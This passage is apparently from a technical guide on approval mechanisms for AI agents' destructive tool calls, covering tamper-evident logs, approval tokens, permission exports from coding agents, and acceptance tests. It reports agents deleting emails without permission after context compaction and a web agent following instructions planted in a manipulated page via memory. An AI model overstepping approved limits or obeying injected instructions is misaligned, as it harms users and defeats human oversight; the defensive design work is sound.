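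This catches an edit to one event, but someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every digest after it. Someone could also delete the last two events and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To catch both, the company can regularly copy the latest digest to a system that the log's administrators can't change. Computing the chain with HMAC also helps, except against someone who holds the key.

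A chain can't show that an action bypassed the log or that an event was false when the program wrote it. Shah and Kathrotia leave hidden routes and floods of fake events as open problems, and their design assumes an honest operator. They tested their records on 240 agent runs with inserted faults. The records caught violations that ordinary tool logs missed, and the checks that needed no model took microseconds.

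### Approval cards

Most logs start with the call and add the decision. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* starts with what the approver was told. Each card has five parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| `action` | The tool's name and a digest of its arguments |
| `reasoning` | The agent's stated intent, up to a fixed length |
| `impact` | A score for the possible damage, with the warnings behind it |
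| `rollback` | How to undo the action, or a mark that nobody can |
| `not_after` | The deadline for a decision |

Bernstein computes one digest over all five parts and writes the whole card to an HMAC chain before anyone decides. The chat client must display the parts word for word, and the decision must include the card's digest. If someone removed the "irreversible" mark from a card, its digest would change and Bernstein would refuse the approval. The command `bernstein audit verify` later checks offline that each approved card still matches its digest and that the decision came before the deadline. Bernstein turns questions from MCP servers into the same kind of card, unless a rule already answers them.

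The card is good evidence of what Bernstein sent the approver, but that content may be inadequate or wrong. The model supplies the stated intent, and the arguments appear only as a digest, which Dana can't read. A card for `delete_accounts` would also need the preview. The digest covers only the card's data, so it doesn't prove that the chat client displayed the card to anyone.

### The guarded-commit design

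Auditors usually read a record after the action. In the guarded-commit design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the program that holds the credential reads the record before the action and acts only if the record is good enough.

The design stores decisions in a ledger, a log that programs can add to but not change. For `delete_accounts`, it would work like this:

1. A component called the transaction manager notes the current version of the company's approval policy and the current end of the ledger. Both stay fixed for this action.
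2. A validator checks the planned steps and works out where the policy requires an approval. It rejects a plan in which any route to the deletion avoids the required one.
3. Dana decides. The ledger gets a record of her decision, her identity and credentials, and a snapshot of the evidence she saw, including the version of the page that displayed it.
4. The adapter, which is the only component with the database credential, checks the record against four conditions and then deletes the accounts.

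The four conditions are:

| Condition | What the adapter checks | A case it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The steps that actually ran included the right kind of approval | The policy requires a security reviewer for over 100 accounts, but only a support manager approved |
| Fixed policy and ledger | The decision used the policy version and ledger position from step 1 | The decision came under version 8, but the transaction started under version 9 |
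| Same content | The action uses exactly what the approver accepted | The list has changed since the decision |
| Safe reuse or automation | An earlier decision or automatic rule really applies here | The earlier reviewer no longer has the right to approve |

The system running the plan records which steps ran, or the validator rebuilds that list from signed events. The model never supplies it. If Dana edits the proposal, the ledger keeps digests of the original, the edit and the result. Applying the edit to the original must produce exactly that result, which is the only version the adapter runs.

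If a condition fails, the adapter does nothing, and the request goes back for another decision or a corrected plan. If the outside service fails after the decision is in the ledger, the adapter retries with an idempotency key computed from the record's digest.

When the system reuses a decision, it always writes a new record. Suppose a reviewer approved a code change last week, and an agent now proposes an identical one in the same repository, with the same test results and policy version. The system can reuse the decision if the reviewer's credentials still qualify. The new record contains the current evidence and policy version, a pointer to last week's decision and the result of the credential check. The pointer must lead to an original decision by a person or an approved automatic rule, not to another reused decision. An auditor can then tell a reused decision from a fresh review, which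 wouldn't be possible if the system only recorded a second `approved=true`.

To find out whether existing data could fill such records, the researchers used 271,035 traces from three public collections. They worked out how many reviews the system could have skipped, and how often its answer would have differed from the recorded human one:

| Traces | Number | Skipped by reusing decisions | Different answers, among all traces | Skipped with automatic rules added | Different answers, among all traces |
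|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine-translated Wikipedia text | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reusing earlier decisions avoided almost no reviews of code changes, because the same change rarely comes up twice. It avoided most reviews of writing suggestions, but in about 38% of the skipped cases, people had made a different decision from the reused one.

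The translation figures show how the ledger helps find a bad rule. The researchers had added a rule that skipped review for short passages that passed checks on terminology and structure. Because the ledger records which rule made each decision, they could trace the extra disagreement to this rule. Reviewers had disagreed with it in about 63% of the cases where it skipped review, sometimes because they smoothed awkward wording that the checks don't cover.

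The researchers reconstructed this evidence from old traces, which they converted into records and assigned policy versions themselves. None of the traces contained proof of a reviewer's credentials, so they could test that part of the design only synthetically. In all 252,386 traces with stored content, replaying the record reproduced the original digest, which shows that the content can survive storage intact. The validator also made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans. But nobody used the system to approve real actions, and the researchers didn't compare it with a working approval process such as GitHub's.

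### What coding agents export

Companies that use coding agents don't have to build all of this themselves, because the products can export their permission decisions. Claude Code exports a `tool_decision` event with the tool's name, an identifier for the call, "accept" or "reject", and a source. Anthropic defines six sources, which have these meanings in the interactive program:

| Source | Meaning |
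|---|---|
| `config` | A setting, saved rule, permission mode or earlier grant decided without a prompt |
| `hook` | A program that the company or developer attached made the decision |
| `user_permanent` | The user approved and chose not to be asked again |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved once, or allowed file access for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | The user closed the prompt without answering |
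| `user_reject` | The user refused |

This is far better than `approved=true`, but `config` covers too much, and the event doesn't identify which rule or setting matched. If a user chooses "don't ask again", the approval is logged as `user_permanent`, but every later call under it is logged as `config`, just like calls that company policy allows. Claude Code also reports `config` when the prompt fails. Outside the interactive program, later calls under a saved rule are still labeled `user_permanent`, so an auditor who counts those events as human decisions would count far too many.

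By default, the export also leaves out the action the agent proposed. The name of any tool on an MCP server that the user has set up appears only as `mcp_tool`, so Dana's approval of `delete_accounts` would look the same as approval of any other such tool. The `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` setting adds the names to the decision event and the arguments to the tool result event. It cuts off each value after 512 characters, so a long list of account numbers would be incomplete.

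Auditors can also use two other events, one that records each change of permission mode, such as a switch to bypassing all prompts, and one that records each time Claude Code summarises a long conversation. Administrators should configure the export in the company's managed settings so that a project's own settings file can't turn it off.

Anthropic's agent for office work, Cowork, uses the same six sources but has the opposite default. According to Anthropic, its export always includes the user's prompts and the tools' arguments, so a company using Cowork has to filter out sensitive data afterward.

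OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, exports no events until someone turns export on. Its `codex.tool_decision` event records whether the decision on a tool call came from the configuration or the user. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the metadata sent with each event includes the conversation's identifier, the model, and the sandbox and approval settings, so an auditor can check whether approval prompts were on.

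Codex can also let a second model approve requests in place of the user. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) describes a March 2026 code change that gives these approvals their own source, `automated_reviewer`. Without a separate label, an auditor could mistake a model's approval for a person's or a fixed rule's.

OpenAI uses these logs itself (OpenAI, 2026). When security software reports that Codex did something unusual on an employee's computer, another AI agent reads the original request, the approval decisions and the tool results. It passes its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real problems.

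The decision events in Claude Code and Codex have no field for what the prompt displayed. The exports can help establish who or what decided, but a company that needs evidence of what Dana saw has to keep its own record of the display.

### What the agent should receive

The agent reads about past approvals too, and it needs much less than the auditor. It needs to know whether the action took effect and whether it may try again:

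| What happened | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| Approved and done | The server deleted 13 of the 14 approved accounts. It kept A-1203, whose owner has logged in. Any further deletion needs a new approval. |
| Approved but not yet run | Dana has approved the deletion. The server hasn't deleted anything yet. |
| Refused | Dana refused because A-1412 still pays. The server deleted nothing. |
| Expired | The approval expired at 09:36. Nobody refused, and the server deleted nothing. Request a new preview. |
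| Failed | The database cancelled the deletion and kept all 14 accounts. |
| Unknown | The server can't confirm whether the deletion took effect. Do not send it again. |

Without any of these messages, the agent has to guess, as Katana's agent did when it described a preview again after the order had gone through. The code that writes the approval record should also send the messages, which should never contain an unused token. Pan and Hou's tools also return evidence and suggested next steps, and after an error they give the cause and a possible correction.

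Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of telling an agent why its call was refused. They ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. In one version, LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call hadn't run. In the other, it also returned the rule the call broke and a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

| | Refusal only | With the rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|
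| Calls blocked | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed properly | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation helped agents stop repeating blocked calls and meet the missing requirement, although they still did so for fewer than one refused action in ten. The difference in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance.

In the same tests, 338 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped would have changed data without the customer's confirmation. All the models came from one family, and the largest had 27 billion parameters, so the number may be quite different for the strongest current models.

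When an action needs confirmation, LeanGuard uses ordinary code to create a consent record instead of relying on the agent's claim that the customer agreed. The record ties the customer's answer to the action, its arguments, the affected item, the state of the data and the details shown to the customer. It works once, and only if all of these still match and nobody has withdrawn it. LeanGuard ignores claims in a tool's output such as "the customer has already approved".

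A mathematical proof shows that LeanGuard allows a call only if the policy does, but it assumes that the consent records are correct and doesn't cover how a conversation is turned into one. In the tests, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. A real system should use a confirmation button and have ordinary code record the click.

### How summaries lose an approval's limits

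When a conversation gets too long for the model, the client replaces the older part of the agent's context with a summary, a step known as compaction. Dana's approval allowed one deletion of 14 named accounts, until 09:36, but the summary may say only "Dana approved deleting inactive accounts", which sounds like permission to do it again next month.

In a very similar test, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which didn't permit any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary left out the instruction to wait.

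The researchers then tested several compaction methods on other tasks with similar instructions, and on average only 17% of the instructions survived. One model kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found the same weakness in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

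Both studies tested users' instructions, not approvals. Summaries probably lose an approval's limits in the same way, because the agent can carry on with its task without them, just as it can without those instructions.

One remedy is to keep the limits separate from the summary. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect the user's instructions and add them back after compaction, over 90% of the instructions survived. An approval's limits are already in the approval record, so the client doesn't need a model to find them. It can add a line such as "approval-71: 14 accounts, one use, used at 09:31:30" after every compaction.

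This makes mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them. In the email test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the limit right after compaction.

Long-term memory, which some agents keep between conversations, has the same problem. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that tested 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the memory system merged old notes and dropped the limits on how the agent could use them. An attacker can also plant a memory. In another study they cite, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later followed them on other websites.

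For these reasons, remembered text should never authorise a call. The agent may remember that Dana approved a deletion and use that memory to explain its work or to find the right record. But when it calls `delete_accounts` again, the server has to look up approval-71 in a store that the agent can't change.

The client also must not be able to rewind that store. Some clients let a user return a conversation to an earlier point. If the approval's status were part of the conversation, going back to 09:31:15 would make the approval unused again, and the agent could use it to delete accounts a second time.

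## Choosing a mechanism and testing it

No single mechanism supplies all five facts behind an approval, so most deployments need a combination. The table below assumes sound versions of each mechanism, where the server accepts the confirm field only after a matching preview and the approval token works only after a person has approved on a separate page.

| | Dry run | Confirm field | Approval token | Approval tag |
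|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preview was made | Yes | Yes | Only if the approval service requires one | Only if the client requests one |
| An entitled person decided | No | No | Yes | The server has to trust the client |
| The decision covers this exact action | No | The arguments match the preview | The arguments match the approval | The server has to trust the client |
| The decision fits the current data | No | Only that the preview is recent | Only that the approval is recent | No |
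| Nobody has used the approval before | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the application stores each request |
| Who can produce the approval | Nobody | The agent | The approver | The client, or whoever controls it |
| What the server stores | Nothing | Recent previews | Pending approvals or used tokens | Nothing |
| Which clients can use it | All | All | All that can show a link | Those with an approval prompt |
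| Calls the model writes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the agent can produce the approval itself, the mechanism catches mistakes but doesn't stop an agent that an attacker has misled. None of the four mechanisms checks whether the data has changed since the preview, so the server needs to check that separately when it commits the deletion.

Elicitation is most like the approval tag, and both need only one call from the model. But elicitation lets the server include its own preview and tie the answer to one call and one user.

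### A developer's local tool

Suppose a developer has an agent rename functions and update tests in a project folder under version control. The developer is the user, the approver and the owner of the files. The agent should edit files in that folder without asking, and the client should use an approval tag for commands that reach outside it. An approval token would add work but little protection, since the agent can usually get the developer's credentials through its terminal.

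Version control can restore only what someone has committed, so the developer should commit everything before the agent starts. Commands that rewrite or delete the commit history should still need approval. For a change that touches hundreds of files, a dry run is worth the extra call because reading a list of files is faster than repairing them.

Some reversible changes still deserve an approval prompt. In Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a person approves every document the agent saves, even though they can roll back a save. This makes sense when other people rely on the data, because a colleague may act on a wrong document before anyone removes it.

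### A company server whose clients support elicitation

For `delete_accounts`, the best choice is a dry run, then elicitation, then a check at commit:

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a read-only preview tool | The agent may notice a wrong filter before anyone has to read a prompt |
| The agent calls `delete_accounts`, and the server repeats the dry run and asks the user | The user sees a preview that the model hasn't shortened or reworded |
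| The server checks the answer, the user, the expiry time and the arguments | The answer belongs to this user and this call |
| In one transaction, the server marks the approval as used, compares the accounts and deletes them | The approval works once and fits the current data |

The model writes two calls, and the client sends three requests. A developer can skip the first step to save a call, but then a person has to catch every bad filter.

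Many clients show their own permission prompt before they send a destructive call, so the user may have to approve the same deletion twice. The client's prompt comes first and shows only the filter, so people learn to click through it. If the server always requests confirmation for deletions, the company can turn off the client's prompt for this tool.

When the employee makes the request, the question has to go to Dana's approval page instead. The page should show who made the request as well as the full preview, because the employee could forward the link with a misleading message. MCP's rules describe a similar trick, where one user persuades another to open a link and log in, and the server then connects the second user's account to the first user's session. The rules therefore require the server to verify who opened the page.

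### The same server with clients that don't support elicitation

Client support is uneven and changing. The Model Context Protocol's official client list, *Example Clients*, tracks elicitation as a separate feature. Katana's developers had dropped elicitation by May 2026 because Claude Desktop and other clients lacked it, but Zscaler now lists both Claude Desktop and Cursor as supporting it. Anthropic is rolling out support for the July revision across its products, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The server should therefore rely on the capabilities declared in each request, not on a list of client names.

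When a request doesn't declare support for elicitation, the server should return a link to an approval page that requires a fresh login. It shouldn't return a token that already works, because a script could get one by leaving out the declaration. If the company has no time to build the page, the server should refuse deletion requests that lack the declaration and return the reason.

The approver may not be at the screen, so this route also needs reminders. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims schedules a reminder after 4 hours, a notice to a manager after 24 hours, and a timeout after 7 days. The preview of 14 accounts will be out of date long before the timeout, so the page should repeat the dry run when Dana opens it.

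### An unattended pipeline

When a pipeline runs at 3 a.m., nobody is available to approve its tool calls. A script that answers every prompt with "accept" only makes the log look as if a person had decided. The safest choice is to leave deletion out of the pipeline's tools. If the job has to delete data, a person should approve a narrow rule in advance, and ordinary code should apply it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues require the company's policy to declare four things before a rule may replace review. For a job that removes old trial accounts, they could be:

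| What the policy declares | Example |
|---|---|
| The cases the rule covers | Trial accounts that never paid, with no login for 730 days, up to 20 a night |
| What the code checks | Payment history, last login and open support tickets |
| What the checks can miss | A trial user who pays through another account |
| How to undo a mistake | The job closes accounts at first and deletes them 30 days later |

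The 30-day delay matters a lot here because it makes each night's changes reversible. The researchers also insist that a record of past agreement isn't enough to justify a rule. Dana may have approved the last 200 deletions of trial accounts, but that doesn't show which of them she would have refused if a customer had had an open ticket.

Under Santos-Grueiro's definition, a standing rule counts as approval only if its issuer derives a separate permission for each action from a recorded scope that covers the operation's whole input. So if tonight's dry run finds 12 accounts, the approval service checks those 12 against the rule and issues a token for only those accounts. The approval record should name the rule and its version, not Dana. If the dry run finds 900 accounts, the job should change nothing and leave a request for Dana to read in the morning.

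Companies should also look for old settings that switched confirmation off. Zscaler removed one in version 0.15.0, so leaving it set now has no effect. A job that relied on it will get a confirmation request instead of completing the deletion.

### Sequences and alternatives

Adding an approval mechanism increases protection if a call must pass it as well as the existing ones, but reduces protection if a call can pass it instead. A server that accepts either an elicitation answer or a confirm field is only as safe as the confirm field, because a misled agent will succeed through whichever route is open. Developers should therefore list every route to the deletion, including administrative scripts and older versions of the tool, before improving the strongest one.

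Very damaging actions may need two approvers. Cloudflare's sample for this counts approvals and rejects a second one from the same user. Like Cloudflare's sample Approve button, it needs to take the user's name from the login, or one person could approve twice under different names. Both people should also approve the same preview. If the list changes after Dana approves it, her approval shouldn't count towards the new version.

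### Acceptance tests

The tests are designed for disposable accounts and several copies of the server behind a load balancer. A script should send the test calls, because an agent might never attempt the bad ones, and a missing check would then go unnoticed. The tester should compare the database before and after each call instead of trusting the server's reply.

The tester should begin with a valid approval and confirm that the server deletes the right accounts, because a server that rejects every request would pass most of the other tests.

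| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm without preview | Sends `confirm=true`, or a made-up approval identifier, in the first call | The server deletes nothing and returns a preview or a question |
| Changed argument | Gets approval for 365 days, then sends 90 | The server refuses |
| Expired approval | With a limit of 600 seconds, uses one approval after 599 seconds and another after 601 | The first works, and the server refuses the second |
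| Second use | Repeats a call that has succeeded | The server returns the stored result or refuses, and deletes nothing more |
| Different user | Sends one user's approved call under another user's login | The server refuses |
| Restart between approval and execution | Restarts every copy after the user approves | The deletion runs once, or the server refuses and the user starts again |
| Two simultaneous redemptions | Sends the same approved call to two copies at once | One copy deletes the accounts, and the other changes nothing |
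| Changed data | Logs in to one of the 14 accounts, then repeats the test with an old account imported instead | The server deletes 13 in the first run, and none in the second |
| Refusal | Refuses one request, then closes another without answering | The server deletes nothing and records the two differently |
| Client without prompts | Leaves out the elicitation declaration | The server returns a link or a clear refusal, and no working token |
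| Missing log storage | Makes the approval log unwritable before the deletion | The server deletes nothing and alerts the operator |

A test can pass for the wrong reason. With MCP's Python library, a call with a changed filter may fail only because it reached a copy of the server with a different key, so the tester should check the server's log to confirm why the call failed.

In the test with a different user, both users should log in through the same client program. The Python library ties the state to the client and the user, but if the company's login check doesn't supply the user's identity, the state is tied only to the client. According to Model Context Protocol, everyone who uses the same client program may then share one identity. If the two users had different clients, the test would pass despite this fault.

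The restart test should also cover the failure of a single server copy. Körbächer recommends shutting down the copy that sent the question and confirming that another can finish the call. Upgrades need a similar test, since two versions of the server may run side by side. To replace a shared key without losing open questions, the operator first gives every copy the new key for checking only, then has them create new state with it, and removes the old key once the last question that depends on it has expired.

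A test that sends simultaneous calls can miss a fault by luck. If the fault shows up in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of catching it, and 300 have about 95%. A more reliable method is to add a short pause, in a test version of the server, between looking up the approval and marking it as used, so that the second call is sure to arrive before the first has marked it.

Testing a client without prompts depends partly on the library. If the client can't show a question, the TypeScript library rejects it with error -32021 before sending it, according to Model Context Protocol's *input_required*. The developer has to check first whether the client can show questions and return the link if it can't, or the model may get an error it can't act on.

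Log storage can also fail after the deletion. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the ledger then shows no commit to the next program that reads it, so the workflow has to block further actions on the same target or ask for a new review. The tester should also disconnect the log at this point and check that the agent receives "unknown" and that the server doesn't repeat the deletion. The workflow should also log the decision before it takes effect. Cloudflare's audit sample writes the decision to a table and only then resumes the workflow, so a failed write should leave the request pending.

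### Measures to watch in service

Once the server is in use, its records show how the approval step is working. Most measures taken from these records can change for more than one reason, so when one changes, it helps to read some of the records behind it.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused | The agent proposes worse calls after an update, or someone is attacking it | The proposals have improved, or approvers have stopped reading |
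| Time to decide | The prompt lacks something, or approvers have too many requests | The prompt is clearer, or people click by reflex |
| Requests that expire unanswered | The notices don't reach anyone, or the approver is away | Reminders work |
| Approvals that expire unused | The agent lost track of the task, or the time limit is too short | The agent resumes its work reliably |
| Failed rechecks | The data change faster than people decide, or a new process edits the same records | Decisions come sooner, or the recheck has stopped running |
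| Calls that don't match their approval | The model rewrites arguments, or the copies no longer share a key | The tool's description is clearer |
| Questions per completed action | The server asks for things it could work out, or its question changes every time | The server asks for everything at once |
| Share of requests from clients without prompts | A client update dropped support, or a script is avoiding the prompt | More clients support elicitation |
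| Unknown outcomes | An outside service is failing or slow to reply | The service has recovered |

Refusals and time to decide are most useful together. If both fall after the number of prompts goes up, approvers have probably stopped reading. If refusals fall while the time stays the same, it's more likely that the proposals have improved. The company can check which explanation is right by occasionally adding a request with a known right answer, such as one to delete a dummy account marked as a paying customer. It should tell approvers in advance that it does this.

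Monthly refusal figures are less likely to mislead than weekly ones because they cover more prompts. At 10 prompts a day, an approver sees 50 in a working week. If 4% of prompts normally deserve a refusal, about 13% of weeks will have none that do, just by chance.

The user's decision time also needs to be measured separately. With elicitation, it falls between two requests, so the server's usual response times don't include it. Körbächer advises reporting the time for each request separately from the time for the whole operation. A shared identifier, such as `approval-71`, can link the requests in the log without exposing `requestState`.

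The operator should also compare the database's own log of deletions with the approval records every day. Each deletion should have a matching commit event. A deletion without one means the request reached the database by another route, and the operator should revoke the credential it used before investigating further.
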